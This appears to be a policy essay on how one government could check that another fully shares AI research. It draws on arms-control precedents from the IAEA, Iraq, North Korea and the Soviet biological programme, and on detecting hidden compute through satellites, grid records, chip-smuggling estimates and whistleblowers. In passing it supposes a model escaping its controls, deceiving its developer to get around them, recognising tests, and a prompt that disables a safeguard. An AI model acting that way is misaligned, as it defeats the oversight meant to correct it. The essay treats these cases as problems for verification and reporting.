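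The United States had similar trouble with its own knowledge. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. The factory stopped making it in 1989, and when the government needed more about ten years later, few records remained and most of the experienced staff had left. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the product was not good enough. They eventually discovered that the original material had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, and that modern purification removed this impurity. Better records would have prevented much of this trouble, but probably not the impurity problem, because the original makers had not known that the impurity mattered.

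This complicates any accusation of withholding. After Soviet specialists left China in 1960, many nuclear projects stalled. Shen and Xia attribute this to missing equipment and unfinished designs as well as a lack of expertise, so it is hard to say how much was due to losing the specialists' know-how. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader at the time, later recalled that his country had kept no secrets from the Chinese. The limits on the lectures show this was untrue, but a head of government may know too little about the technology to realise what is missing.

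The Soviet Union had the same problem when it was the recipient. In 1958 China obtained an unexploded American Sidewinder missile, and after months of Soviet requests it reluctantly handed the missile over. The Soviets could see that the heat-seeking sensor was missing, but not whether the Chinese had lost it or kept it.

Tacit knowledge is probably less of an obstacle in AI than it was with lasers or warheads, because B can run A's exact code without understanding why A's engineers made each choice. B should ask for the code before it draws conclusions from a failed replication. If A supplies the code and it reproduces the result, the problem was in the written description. If A sends only prose, B has more reason to be suspicious, although A may be protecting a trade secret.

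### Matching the test to the claim

The cost of checking varies enormously from one item of knowledge to another:

| What A shares | How B can test it | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| A trick that makes models misbehave | Try it on B's own models | Minutes of work |
| A mathematical proof in computer-readable form | Run a proof checker | Usually very little |
| A small training method, with code and seeds | Repeat it, with and without the method | Tens or hundreds of dollars |
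| A model's score | Set new questions after A has committed to the weights | Minutes of computing |
| A reasoning method like R1's | Repeat the reinforcement learning | About $300,000, given a suitable starting model |
| A method said to work only at the scale of V3 | Train two full models, one without the method | About $11 million |

For claims that are expensive to test, A and B could share the cost of a joint run in a facility that both can watch. They should agree beforehand on what result would refute the claim, and A's engineers should be present so that neither side can blame a failure on B's inexperience. Eleven million dollars is a lot to spend on one report, but it is a small expense for a government about to base its safety policy on that report.

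B cannot confirm a report of an accident by spending money, because it cannot make the accident happen again. A could prepare for this by sending B a cryptographic commitment to its system logs every day. If A later reported that a model had escaped its controls on 3 March, B could ask for that day's log and check it against the commitment, which A had sent before it knew the day would matter. This would expose a story that A made up afterwards, provided that A had not already falsified the log when it committed to it.

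## Can research that was never declared be found?

B can repeat an experiment only if A has reported it. To find undeclared work, B has to look for the traces it leaves, which depend on its size. A large training run needs thousands of chips, a building to hold them, a great deal of electricity and usually hundreds of staff. A small experiment may need only one rack of chips and a few people. An idea in someone's head or notebook leaves almost no physical trace, so B will learn of it only if somebody talks or if A later builds something that depends on it.

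### Finding large sites from above

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that a secret training run of 10²⁷ operations would occupy about 20,000 H100 chips for two years. The chips would draw 32 megawatts, as much as 26,000 American homes, so B might hope to spot the site from space.

Satellite images are good evidence about sites that B already knows about. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares pictures of two data centres with what companies and officials said about them. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its new data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. In Memphis, Tennessee, the AI company xAI had permission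 for 15 gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35. B could use such pictures to check A's statement that a site is half built or has a certain power supply.

The Federation of American Scientists is much less hopeful about finding a data centre at an unknown location. The buildings may look too ordinary, and pictures of a roof don't show which chips are underneath. Archived images help a little, because if an informant gave B an address, B could look up when construction began. The images of Ajman, for example, go back to May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project.

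Koopmanschap and Barten base their satellite threshold of about 10,000 chips on a test of a program that picks out data centres in images. The program recognised every site above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 chips) and missed all the smaller ones, but the sample had only four of those, and nobody had tried to disguise any of the sites. If A tried to disguise a site, they think B could not rule out a hidden one of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

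### Chips that nobody declared

B could also try compute accounting, but smuggling makes A's total number of chips uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents entered China through 2025 in breach of American export controls, with a median estimate of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100. The median corresponds to a smaller number of physical chips, about 466,000, because many were newer, faster models.

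A smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a user in China, so Epoch AI made two estimates:

- For the supply side, it collected allegations from indictments and press reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it to allow for smuggling that nobody has noticed. The median was about 530,000.
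- For the Chinese market, it multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handled. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each moving somewhere between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. After an addition for chips that bypass these dealers, the median was about 700,000.

Epoch AI then combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the supply side. Their rough agreement is encouraging, but they are not fully independent, since some of the same chips probably appear in both. About nine-tenths of the alleged total comes from just two cases, an indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro and press reports of chips missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

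The range is wide mostly because the share of smuggling that investigators uncover is unknown. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a range of 10 to 80 per cent (10 to 60 in a note to the same report). Suppose 150,000 of the alleged chips really arrived. The true total would be about 190,000 if investigators uncover 80 per cent of smuggling, 600,000 if they uncover 25 per cent, and 1.5 million if they uncover 10 per cent.

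This uncertainty carries over directly to any ceiling on hidden work. Epoch AI's figures imply that China got about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by legal purchase and domestic production. Suppose China accounted for every one of those and declared none of the smuggled ones:

| Smuggled H100-equivalents | Share of China's total | Time to train a model with 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 19 per cent | 51 days |
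| 660,000 | 35 per cent | 22 days |
| 1.6 million | 57 per cent | 9 days |

The last column scales Parshall's estimate and assumes that all the chips could work on one model, which is unlikely because hundreds of buyers own them. Even so, a cautious B would have to set the ceiling at 1.6 million, more than everything China had declared. In the earlier example, A held about a million chips and accounted for 920,000, and a 10 per cent error in B's estimate put the ceiling at 180,000. Epoch AI's upper figure for China's total is about 50 per cent above its median, and an error of that size would raise A's ceiling to 580,000.

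Smuggled chips are not necessarily used for secret research. Selling them is legal inside China, so the Chinese government could probably count many of them if it wanted to. But a declaration that listed them would help Washington find the suppliers, so Beijing has a reason to leave them out even if they are only used to answer customers' questions. B could promise not to use A's declaration to enforce export controls. That might produce a more accurate count than another year of investigation, though B's prosecutors would dislike the arrangement.

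### Small sites on the electricity grid

Parshall examines whether electricity records could reveal sites with as few as 16 H100s. With cooling, a site of that size draws about 26 kilowatts, roughly as much as 20 American households. It draws that power day and night, whereas most businesses use much less when they are closed. If the site had its own electricity meter, an analyst who compared customers' electricity use would usually notice it.

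Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. In British Columbia in the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. The power company compared the electricity entering each part of its network with the amount recorded by customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 growing sites at the peak, each drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts. The same comparison would not reveal an AI laboratory that pays for its electricity, because the meters would record what it used.

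It is harder to find a small site that shares the supply of a much larger business. By Parshall's estimate, about 235,000 places in the United States could hide 16 chips in this way, and the records alone would not show which of them did. Inspectors would have to visit some at random. The number of visits they need depends on how many hidden sites there are, because finding one is enough to expose the project. If *m* of *N* possible places hide a site and inspectors visit *n* of them, the chance that they miss every one is about

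(1 − *n*/*N*)^*m*.

For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one site within two years, the numbers are as follows. The first three rows are Parshall's, and the last applies the same formula to a single site:

| Hidden project | Sites of 16 chips | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| Training run of 10²⁷ operations | 1,313 | 267 |
| Training run of 10²⁶ operations | 131 | 2,649 |
| Training run of 10²⁵ operations | 13 | 24,112 |
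| One small laboratory | 1 | about 112,000 |

A government could manage the first three, since the American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. It could not manage the last, which matters most for shared research because a single site of 16 chips could run the sixty missing experiments in 78 days, at 500 chip-hours per experiment.

These figures also assume that every visit to a hidden site uncovers it. If inspectors recognised only half of the hidden sites they visited, they would need about twice as many visits. Parshall is also writing about a government that polices its own territory and trusts its own grid's readings, whereas B would rely on A's power companies or on meters that A had allowed it to install.

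B may not need to be 95 per cent sure of success to deter A. If *G* is what A gains from an undiscovered project and *L* is what it loses when B finds out, cheating pays only if the chance of discovery is below

*G* / (*G* + *L*).

If A would gain as much from hiding research undetected as it would lose if caught, a 50 per cent chance of discovery is enough to deter it. If the gain would be three times the loss, B needs a 75 per cent chance. A state that has promised only to share research may lose little beyond the exchange itself, so B might need a better search to protect a modest agreement than to protect one with heavy penalties.

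### How much computing a discovery needs

Small sites are hard to find, which would matter less if important discoveries needed large clusters. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on this, and estimates that half of such discoveries needed no more than eight H100s. Barnett listed 36 innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used in the main stage of training, then added up the computing behind the experiments reported in the paper that introduced each one. Nine of the 36 needed almost no computing because they were faster ways to get mathematically identical results, so nobody had to train a whole model to check them.

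One of the innovations is the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that most language models still use. If eight H100s ran at 40 per cent of their rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, they would need the following times:

| Work | Operations | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments in the transformer paper | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 3.5 hours |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of a transformer | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.3 days |
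| Median innovation in 2028, on Barnett's projection | 10²⁴ | 10 years |

The last row is the best reason to think that small hidden laboratories will matter less. Barnett found that the computation needed for an innovation grew about two and a half times a year, excluding innovations that needed a negligible amount. If that growth continues to 2028, the typical discovery will take 10²⁴ operations and about 1,000 H100s. But researchers may be using more chips because they have more, and Barnett expects that a shortage would push them towards smaller experiments and ideas that need less computation.

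Barnett counted only the experiments that appeared in the papers, which leaves out the failures. Even if there were 19 failed attempts of equal size for every success, eight H100s could do all the work behind the transformer in three days. The count also leaves out the compute needed to show that a method still works in a large model, which is a more serious omission because some gains shrink as models grow. A could find a promising method on eight chips and not know whether it would help at full scale. It would then have to run a large test, which B would be more likely to notice, or try the method in a model it was going to train and declare anyway.

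Much safety research doesn't need a test of that kind. For example, if A's researchers discover that a certain prompt disables a safeguard, they can confirm it in minutes on a finished model. Barnett also looked only at the main stage of training. The later stages generally used much less computing at the time, so the experiments behind them may have used less too.

AI systems may also reduce the number of chips research needs, if they become better than people at choosing experiments. *TastyBench*, a proposal for measuring this skill in language models, calls it research taste and argues that it multiplies what a researcher gets from a given amount of computing. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares the research taste of AI systems with that of human experts. According to *rTaste* (2026), a separate test of research judgement, TasteVal gives a model a fixed task and measures how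 efficiently it can reach an expert's score by running experiments.

If an AI system needed half as much experimental computing as A's researchers to reach the same result, eight chips would do the work of 16. To cancel the growth that Barnett found, this efficiency would have to grow by a factor of about 2.5 each year. A high score on fixed tasks would not be enough to show that hidden laboratories will gain this much, because such tasks mainly test the choice of how to approach a problem, which *TastyBench* distinguishes from the choice of the problem itself. The model that plans the experiments also has to run on chips. Still, B should allow for the possibility that a hidden laboratory of a given size will achieve more each year.

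### What staff might reveal

Only people could tell B about all three kinds of hidden work, including ideas that never reached a computer. Baker and colleagues argue that whistleblower programmes and interviews should be used alongside the technical methods because they are simple, have precedents and could start soon. Regulators already depend on informants. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission paid whistleblowers about $600 million.

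An informant can help reveal undeclared research without knowing of a plot to hide it. Under one of Baker and colleagues' proposals, an engineer would sit at a guarded computer and read what A had declared about the engineer's own work. B's representative could not see the declaration, and A's representative could not see which parts the engineer read. The engineer might notice that a cluster declared idle in March was busy all month. To limit leaks, A and B would agree in advance which questions B may ask and how much the engineer may disclose.

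Large projects are especially likely to be reported by someone who knows about them. Meta named 529 contributors to Llama 3, and builders, electricians, suppliers and accountants would also know something about a project of that size. If each of the 529 independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so would be over 99 per cent. For a team of ten it would be about 10 per cent, and lower if A picked the ten for their loyalty.

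Harack and colleagues doubt that any whistleblower scheme would work against a secret government programme. A can hide the work from everyone who takes part in the scheme. It can also threaten potential informants or their families, and B has no good way to confirm that A hasn't done so. They consider limiting each person's message to a single yes or no and pooling the answers, which would protect A's other secrets and make informants harder to identify. This wouldn't help if nobody who visits B's office knows about the programme. They conclude that whistleblower systems can be useful in fairly open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but assume that these systems are not useful for regulating armed forces or secret state projects.

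Baker and colleagues largely accept this and say that loyalty and strict separation between teams might defeat both methods. The difference is mostly in emphasis, because their proposals concern projects with thousands of chips, which A can't easily run without outsiders. Defectors have exposed secret weapons programmes before, but B can't rely on one coming forward.

Automation will probably make undeclared research harder to find by reducing the number of people who know about it. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could require AI systems that do research to be trained to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A could remove that training from its own systems, but it would need engineers to do so, and they could become informants.

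### What governments learn from their own laboratories

A's government can't declare research it has never heard of. In 2026 the main AI laws require developers to tell their governments about very large models, public services and serious incidents, but not about most research.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and the largest must also send it regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Companies must report an incident if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. The duty to report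 incidents would therefore not cover most of A's 200 reports on models that recognise tests.

These reports go to a state office. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also required companies to tell the federal government when they trained very large models and to give it the results of safety tests, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ operations. Eight H100 chips would take about a century to perform that many. The Act also exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require some public services to undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms, but they do not apply to organisations that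 develop AI without offering it to the public.

The minister who signs A's declaration would learn of little relevant research from reports like these. Before suspecting deception, B should therefore ask whether A has any law that would bring the research to the minister's attention. A could pass a law requiring laboratories to report work on the treaty's subjects, regardless of how few chips they used. Whistleblower protection would be more promising here than between rival states, because employees would be reporting a company to their own government. California's law already forbids companies to punish safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the American authorities, but it does not protect anyone who tells B.

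### What a year of finding nothing is worth

Suppose B thinks at the outset that there is a 20 per cent chance that A has a hidden programme. B then searches for a year with satellites, electricity records, inspections and interviews, and finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, what B should believe afterwards depends on how likely the search was to find a programme if one existed:

| | Search would catch it 70 per cent of the time | Search would catch it 20 per cent of the time |
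|---|---|---|
| At the outset | 20 per cent | 20 per cent |
| After one clean year | 7 per cent | 17 per cent |
| After two | 2 per cent | 14 per cent |
| After three | 0.7 per cent | 11 per cent |

A single year of inspections that find nothing removes most of B's suspicion if the search is good, but three such years remove less than half of it if the search is poor. An official could truthfully announce in either case that three years of inspections had found nothing, so the announcement is hard to interpret without knowing how good the search was.

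The lower rows are calculated as if each year's search had an independent chance of finding a hidden programme. That may be wrong, because a programme missed once may have been missed for a lasting reason, such as being housed in a building that nobody thinks to visit. Suppose B does not know which column it is in and considers them equally likely. After three clean years, the chance of a hidden programme is 6 per cent. Using the columns' average of 45 per cent would give 4 per cent, which is too low because if a programme has survived three searches, the searches were probably poor ones.

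The two columns may also describe the same search applied to different targets. A search that would catch 70 per cent of large training runs might catch 20 per cent of small laboratories and almost no unrecorded ideas. If B's initial 20 per cent was made up of a 10 per cent chance of a large run and a 10 per cent chance of a small laboratory, a year in which the search found nothing would lower the chance of a large run to about 3 per cent, but the chance of a small laboratory only to about 9 per cent. B could then be fairly confident that A was not secretly training a leading model, but would still know little about the sixty missing experiments.

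### Testing the searchers

The rates of 70 and 20 per cent are invented, and B would do better to measure the real ones. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for red teaming, in which testers try to defeat a system. For undeclared research, a neutral team could set up harmless projects of various sizes in a cooperating country and see how many the searchers find. The team should keep the number secret. It should also include innocent sites that look suspicious, to show how often the searchers would accuse an honest state.

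If the searchers found 14 of 20 planted projects, their estimated success rate would be 70 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 46 to 88 per cent. After a clean year, B's initial 20 per cent would then fall to between 3 and 12 per cent. If they found 70 per cent of 80 planted projects, that range would narrow to between about 5 and 9 per cent. The team would need 80 planted projects of each size, because B can learn very little about whether the searchers would find an eight-chip project from their success in finding one with 10,000 chips.

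A trial would probably overstate how well searchers can find hidden projects, because people who hide a harmless project for a few months have less at stake and fewer resources than officials who protect a state secret. Spying is especially hard to test, because B's intelligence services won't want A to learn what they can find, and a published list of the projects they missed would show A how to hide its own. Inspections, electricity records and interviews are better suited to a trial, provided the organisers keep the detailed results secret.

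Trials could also cover ideas that leave no physical trace. The organisers could teach an unpublished result to a few researchers in some of the laboratories, ask them to conceal it, and have interviewers judge which laboratories those researchers worked in. If the interviewers did no better than chance, B should give no weight to interviews in which nobody admitted to undeclared research.

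## What happened when states were required to disclose everything

Planted projects can only imitate a state that is hiding something it values. Real cases are rarer, but several governments have had to account for an entire weapons programme, and investigators later learned how much most of them had left out. The IAEA has long experience of checking such accounts, but for its first two decades of inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) it hardly looked for omissions.

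### How the IAEA began to look for what was missing

States without nuclear weapons that join the NPT promise never to acquire them and sign an agreement that puts all their nuclear material under safeguards. Until 1991, inspectors checked that material one facility at a time. *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the method with a store of 40 cans, each of which should hold about two kilograms of plutonium. If the operator has secretly emptied four, an inspector who examines 18 cans at random has about a 90 per cent chance of finding an empty one. This works because the inspector has a list of the cans, so it would not reveal an extra can in a building that the state never mentioned.

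Richard Hooper, a former safeguards official, wrote for the IAEA (2003) that inspectors had tacitly assumed each state's first report to be complete. They dropped that assumption after the Gulf War of 1991, when they found that Iraq, an NPT member, had run secret uranium enrichment programmes on a billion-dollar scale. Some of the work took place in buildings next to ones they regularly inspected. The IAEA could in principle have demanded a special inspection, beyond the agreed routine. But Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, point out that it had no information about where to look.

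The IAEA's Board of Governors, on which 35 member states sit, then made several decisions that widened the inspectors' task:

- In September 1991 it asked them to verify that South Africa's inventory was complete as well as correct.
- In February 1992 it reaffirmed their right to make special inspections anywhere in a state with a comprehensive agreement, if they had reason to suspect unreported nuclear activities.
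- In June 1992 it reported Romania's former regime to the UN Security Council for a breach that the new Romanian government had itself revealed.
- In February 1993 it told North Korea that access to two suspected sites was essential and urgent.

The IAEA also reviewed its methods. It could adopt some new ones under the existing agreements, such as unannounced inspections and swabbing declared sites for traces of undeclared work. Others needed new consent from each state, and these became the Additional Protocol of 1997, which created the duty, described earlier, to declare research. The protocol also gives inspectors access to every building on a nuclear site and to related places such as uranium mines. By 2020, 54 of the 63 states with nuclear facilities and comprehensive agreements had a protocol in force.

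Most importantly, the IAEA began to evaluate each state as a whole. Its analysts check whether a country's imports fit its declared programme, whether its research fits its stated plans, and whether closed plants really are closed. They also identify the routes by which it could obtain material for a bomb. If everything fits and the state has a protocol in force, the IAEA may draw the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. The state then gets fewer inspections. At some power reactors, the number can fall from four a year to one. An AI agreement could similarly offer A lighter checks in return for a more open declaration.

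### The dispute over the right to look

In 2012 Russia and some other states challenged this approach. Laura Rockwood, who worked in the IAEA's legal office from 1985 to 2013, defends the agency's authority in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. The standard safeguards agreement gives the agency the right and obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in peaceful activities. When states negotiated that text in 1970 and 1971, they rejected a proposal to limit inspections to material a state had reported. Rockwood adds that the Board had already applied the broader reading, which covers unreported material, to South Africa and North Korea before anyone proposed a protocol. On this view, the authority to check completeness comes from the original agreement, and the protocol only supplies better tools.

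Some critics accepted that the IAEA could follow up signs of hidden work but denied that it could search for such signs. Rockwood answers with a story told by Hans Blix, then the agency's head, about someone who looks for a lost key under a street lamp because it is easier to see there.

Dan Joyner, an international lawyer, replies in Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura Rockwood* that the same clause of the agreement applies safeguards "in accordance with the terms of this Agreement", and that those terms mostly set out how to check declared material. The only way to look for undeclared material is a special inspection. Joyner concludes that the IAEA has only the authority these tools give it, and that the Board cannot rewrite a treaty between the agency and an individual state. He cites the IAEA's official history and a memoir by its former head Mohamed ElBaradei as evidence that inspectors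 had for decades checked only what states declared. He also argues that if the original agreement already let the IAEA search anywhere, the protocol would reduce its powers, because the protocol limits visits.

That last argument seems aimed at a broader claim than Rockwood makes, since she accepts that the original agreement provides few tools. Joyner's position fits poorly with the rejected proposal, as Rockwood's does with twenty years of narrow practice. Their practical disagreement is over whether, in a state that has not accepted a protocol, the IAEA may search for signs of hidden work on its own initiative and withhold its approval until it is satisfied.

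B could avoid such a dispute if the text of an AI agreement established B's right to judge whether A's sharing is complete and specified what B may do to find out. If the text covers only the right to judge, A can argue that each request for access goes beyond the agreement, and it will probably do so just when B has grounds for suspicion.

### Five states and what they declared

The record since the 1970s includes one clear success, and the failures took very different lengths of time to come to light:

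| State | What it declared | What exposed or confirmed the truth | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1992 | One small batch of separated plutonium | Samples that pointed to several batches | Months, though the total remains unknown |
| South Africa, 1991 | A large stock of highly enriched uranium | Operating records, samples, interviews and open access | About a year |
| Iraq, 1991 | No biological weapons programme | Import records, then a defection | About four years |
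| Iraq, 2002 | No remaining banned weapons | A search of the occupied country | Nearly two years |
| Soviet Union, from 1975 | No offensive biological work | Defectors | About 15 years |
| Syria, 2013 | Chemical weapons activity at 26 locations | Attacks and samples, then a change of government | More than 12 years, and unfinished |

### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. It then declared that it had extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and swabbed the equipment.

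The samples could be dated. Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, half of which turns into another element, americium, in about 14.3 years. Extraction removes the americium, so the amount that has grown back shows when the extraction took place. After *t* years, the share of the plutonium-241 that has turned into americium is

1 − 2^(−*t*/14.3),

or 4.7 per cent after one year, 9.2 per cent after two and 13.5 per cent after three. If North Korea had extracted plutonium only once, every sample should have been about the same age. The ages differed, and the IAEA concluded that there had been several extractions.

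This showed that the declaration was false, but not how much plutonium was missing from it. To estimate that, the IAEA wanted samples of the waste, and American satellite images showed two undeclared structures where North Korea seemed to be storing it. North Korea refused to let inspectors in. In March 1993 it announced that it was leaving the NPT, then suspended its withdrawal the day before it was due to take effect. A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's declared facilities but did not establish how much plutonium was missing. Hooper reported in 2003 that the IAEA still could not say whether the original declaration was complete. By then North Korea had left the treaty, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb.

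The government cooperated well at first but became obstructive once the inspectors found problems. B should expect similar behavior from a state with something to hide. B would be wise to ask early for the access it most needs, before A knows which samples or logs will reveal problems.

### South Africa's uranium

South Africa's first declaration, in 1991, was harder to believe because it listed large quantities of highly enriched uranium and the country had run an enrichment plant for years without inspections. The IAEA had to work out whether the plant could have made more than South Africa declared.

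The plant's records helped because uranium that goes into an enrichment plant has to come out again, either as product or as waste. If *F* is the weight of uranium fed in, and *f*, *p* and *w* are the shares of the useful isotope, uranium-235, in the feed, product and waste, the weight of the product is

*F* × (*f* − *w*) / (*p* − *w*).

Suppose a plant processes 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which contains 0.711 per cent uranium-235, into product at 90 per cent. If the waste contains 0.30 per cent, the plant made about 458 kilograms of product; if the waste contains 0.32 per cent, it made about 436. An error of 0.02 percentage points in the waste records could therefore hide 22 kilograms, nearly as much as the IAEA considers enough for a bomb. Even good production records leave some uncertainty, so inspectors also looked at uranium mining and equipment imports, took environmental samples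 and interviewed the people who had run the programme.

In 1992 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that South Africa's inventory was incomplete. Rosenthal and colleagues attribute this result to the country's cooperation, which went well beyond its legal duties. The finding falls short of confirming that the inventory was complete, but it is about as close as inspectors have come to verifying that a state with a large secret programme had declared everything.

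When the IAEA reported, South Africa still had not admitted that it had built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. The agreement required it to list its nuclear material but not to say how it had used that material, so its declaration could be complete without mentioning the bombs. President de Klerk revealed the programme in 1993, and inspectors then verified that South Africa had dismantled it. An AI agreement could have the same gap. If A promised to share its results but not the purpose of the work, B might receive every report and still not learn that A had been building a weapon.

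### Iraq's two kinds of failure

After the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. In its first declarations, in April 1991, Iraq admitted to having some chemical weapons and missiles but denied having a biological weapons programme. In June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying uranium enrichment equipment away from a site they were trying to enter, and Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme within weeks.

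The inspectors had far greater powers than under an ordinary safeguards agreement, because the Security Council had given them access to any site at any time. But the inspectors still had to choose which sites to visit, since "anywhere could not mean everywhere", as Rosenthal and colleagues observe. To find undeclared sites, the inspectors relied on information from other governments.

That summer Iraq secretly destroyed many of the weapons it had not declared, along with many of the relevant records. It admitted this in March 1992 and went on issuing disclosures that it called "full, final and complete". It continued to deny making biological weapons until import records made the denial hard to believe. Suppliers had sold Iraq about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed, and inspectors could not account for about 17 tonnes. In July 1995 Iraq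 admitted that it had produced biological agents, but said it had never put them into weapons.

On 8 August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq's government had to assume that he would tell everything, so it disclosed a great deal before he had said much. Within two weeks it admitted to filling bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and led inspectors to a chicken farm where they found more than half a million pages of documents. Officials blamed Kamel for hiding them.

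Kamel also told the inspectors that he had ordered the destruction of all the weapons. This was hard to confirm because he had helped run the deception and the destruction had left few records. He returned to Iraq in February 1996 and was killed within days. The inspectors kept the interview confidential, and it became public only in early 2003.

In November 2002 the Security Council demanded an accurate, full and complete new declaration from Iraq, which delivered about 12,000 pages on 7 December. Blix, who by then led the inspectors responsible for chemical and biological weapons, said that most of it repeated earlier documents. One of the large gaps was 6,500 chemical bombs that were unaccounted for. Iraq had declared that it dropped 19,500 between 1983 and 1988, but an Iraqi air force document indicated that it dropped 13,000.

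To prove that the weapons were gone, Iraq proposed measuring traces in the soil where it said it had poured away its anthrax. Blix pointed out that even if scientists could estimate how much Iraq had dumped there, they would also need to know how much it had made. Iraq had lost its best chance of proving that it had destroyed all the weapons by destroying them in secret.

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than a thousand people, then searched the country and questioned captured officials. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991, had abandoned its biological weapons programme by 1996 and had not restarted its nuclear programme. It also found that Saddam Hussein had hoped to resume some of this work once sanctions ended, and had wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. American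 troops later found about 5,000 old chemical munitions, mostly corroded and all made before 1991. Iraq's 2002 declaration was therefore not strictly complete, but its main claim was right.

The nuclear inspectors had done better, partly because they had an easier question to answer. They looked for signs that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and found none. Rockwood notes that the IAEA therefore concluded with high confidence, and correctly, that Iraq had not restarted it, while acknowledging that it could not prove a negative. B might do well to put more effort into finding out whether A has an active hidden project than into accounting for every old experiment.

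### The Soviet biological programme

The closest precedent for hidden AI research is probably the Soviet biological weapons programme, because much of it was laboratory work that could pass for civilian science. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, came into force in 1975 with no inspectors, and the Soviet Union was one of its three depositary states. Around the same time, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, to develop new biological weapons. It eventually employed about 30,000 people. From 1987, members of the convention exchanged information about their high-security laboratories each year, but the Soviet Union declared no offensive work.

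One conspicuous physical clue was an anthrax outbreak that killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979. The United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found their account plausible. President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible. A 1994 study showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the same day.

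The programme started to come to light in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that was hard to justify for vaccine research, but their hosts continued to deny everything. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, defected to the United States in 1992 and gave a much fuller account. Russia agreed that year to allow further visits, but the arrangement soon broke down, and outsiders never got into the main military laboratories.

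One revealing defection in 15 years from an organisation with 30,000 staff is one per 450,000 person-years of work. At that rate, a team of ten would go 45,000 years, on average, before a member exposed it. This estimate is very crude, because it comes from one case in a police state that rarely let its scientists travel, and many of the staff did not know what their work was for. But it suggests that B needs evidence before assuming, as in the earlier whistleblower example, that each member of a secret project has a one per cent chance of reporting it.

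Even with Pasechnik's account, the 1991 visitors had trouble proving what they saw. Equipment for growing bacteria can be used to make either vaccines or weapons, and scientists can clean a room before visitors arrive. An AI laboratory would be at least as hard to interpret, because the same chips can run forbidden, undeclared and ordinary work.

### Syria since the fall of Assad

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States threatened to attack. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, has since verified the destruction of all 27 facilities and all the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014.

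Syria had amended its declaration at least 17 times by mid-2021, once to add a plant for making the poison ricin. Inspectors found traces of nerve agents at places where Syria had declared none. In April 2017, a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and a joint investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations held the Syrian government responsible for it. Inspectors identified 26 problems in the declaration after 2014 and had resolved only seven of them when President Assad fell in December 2024.

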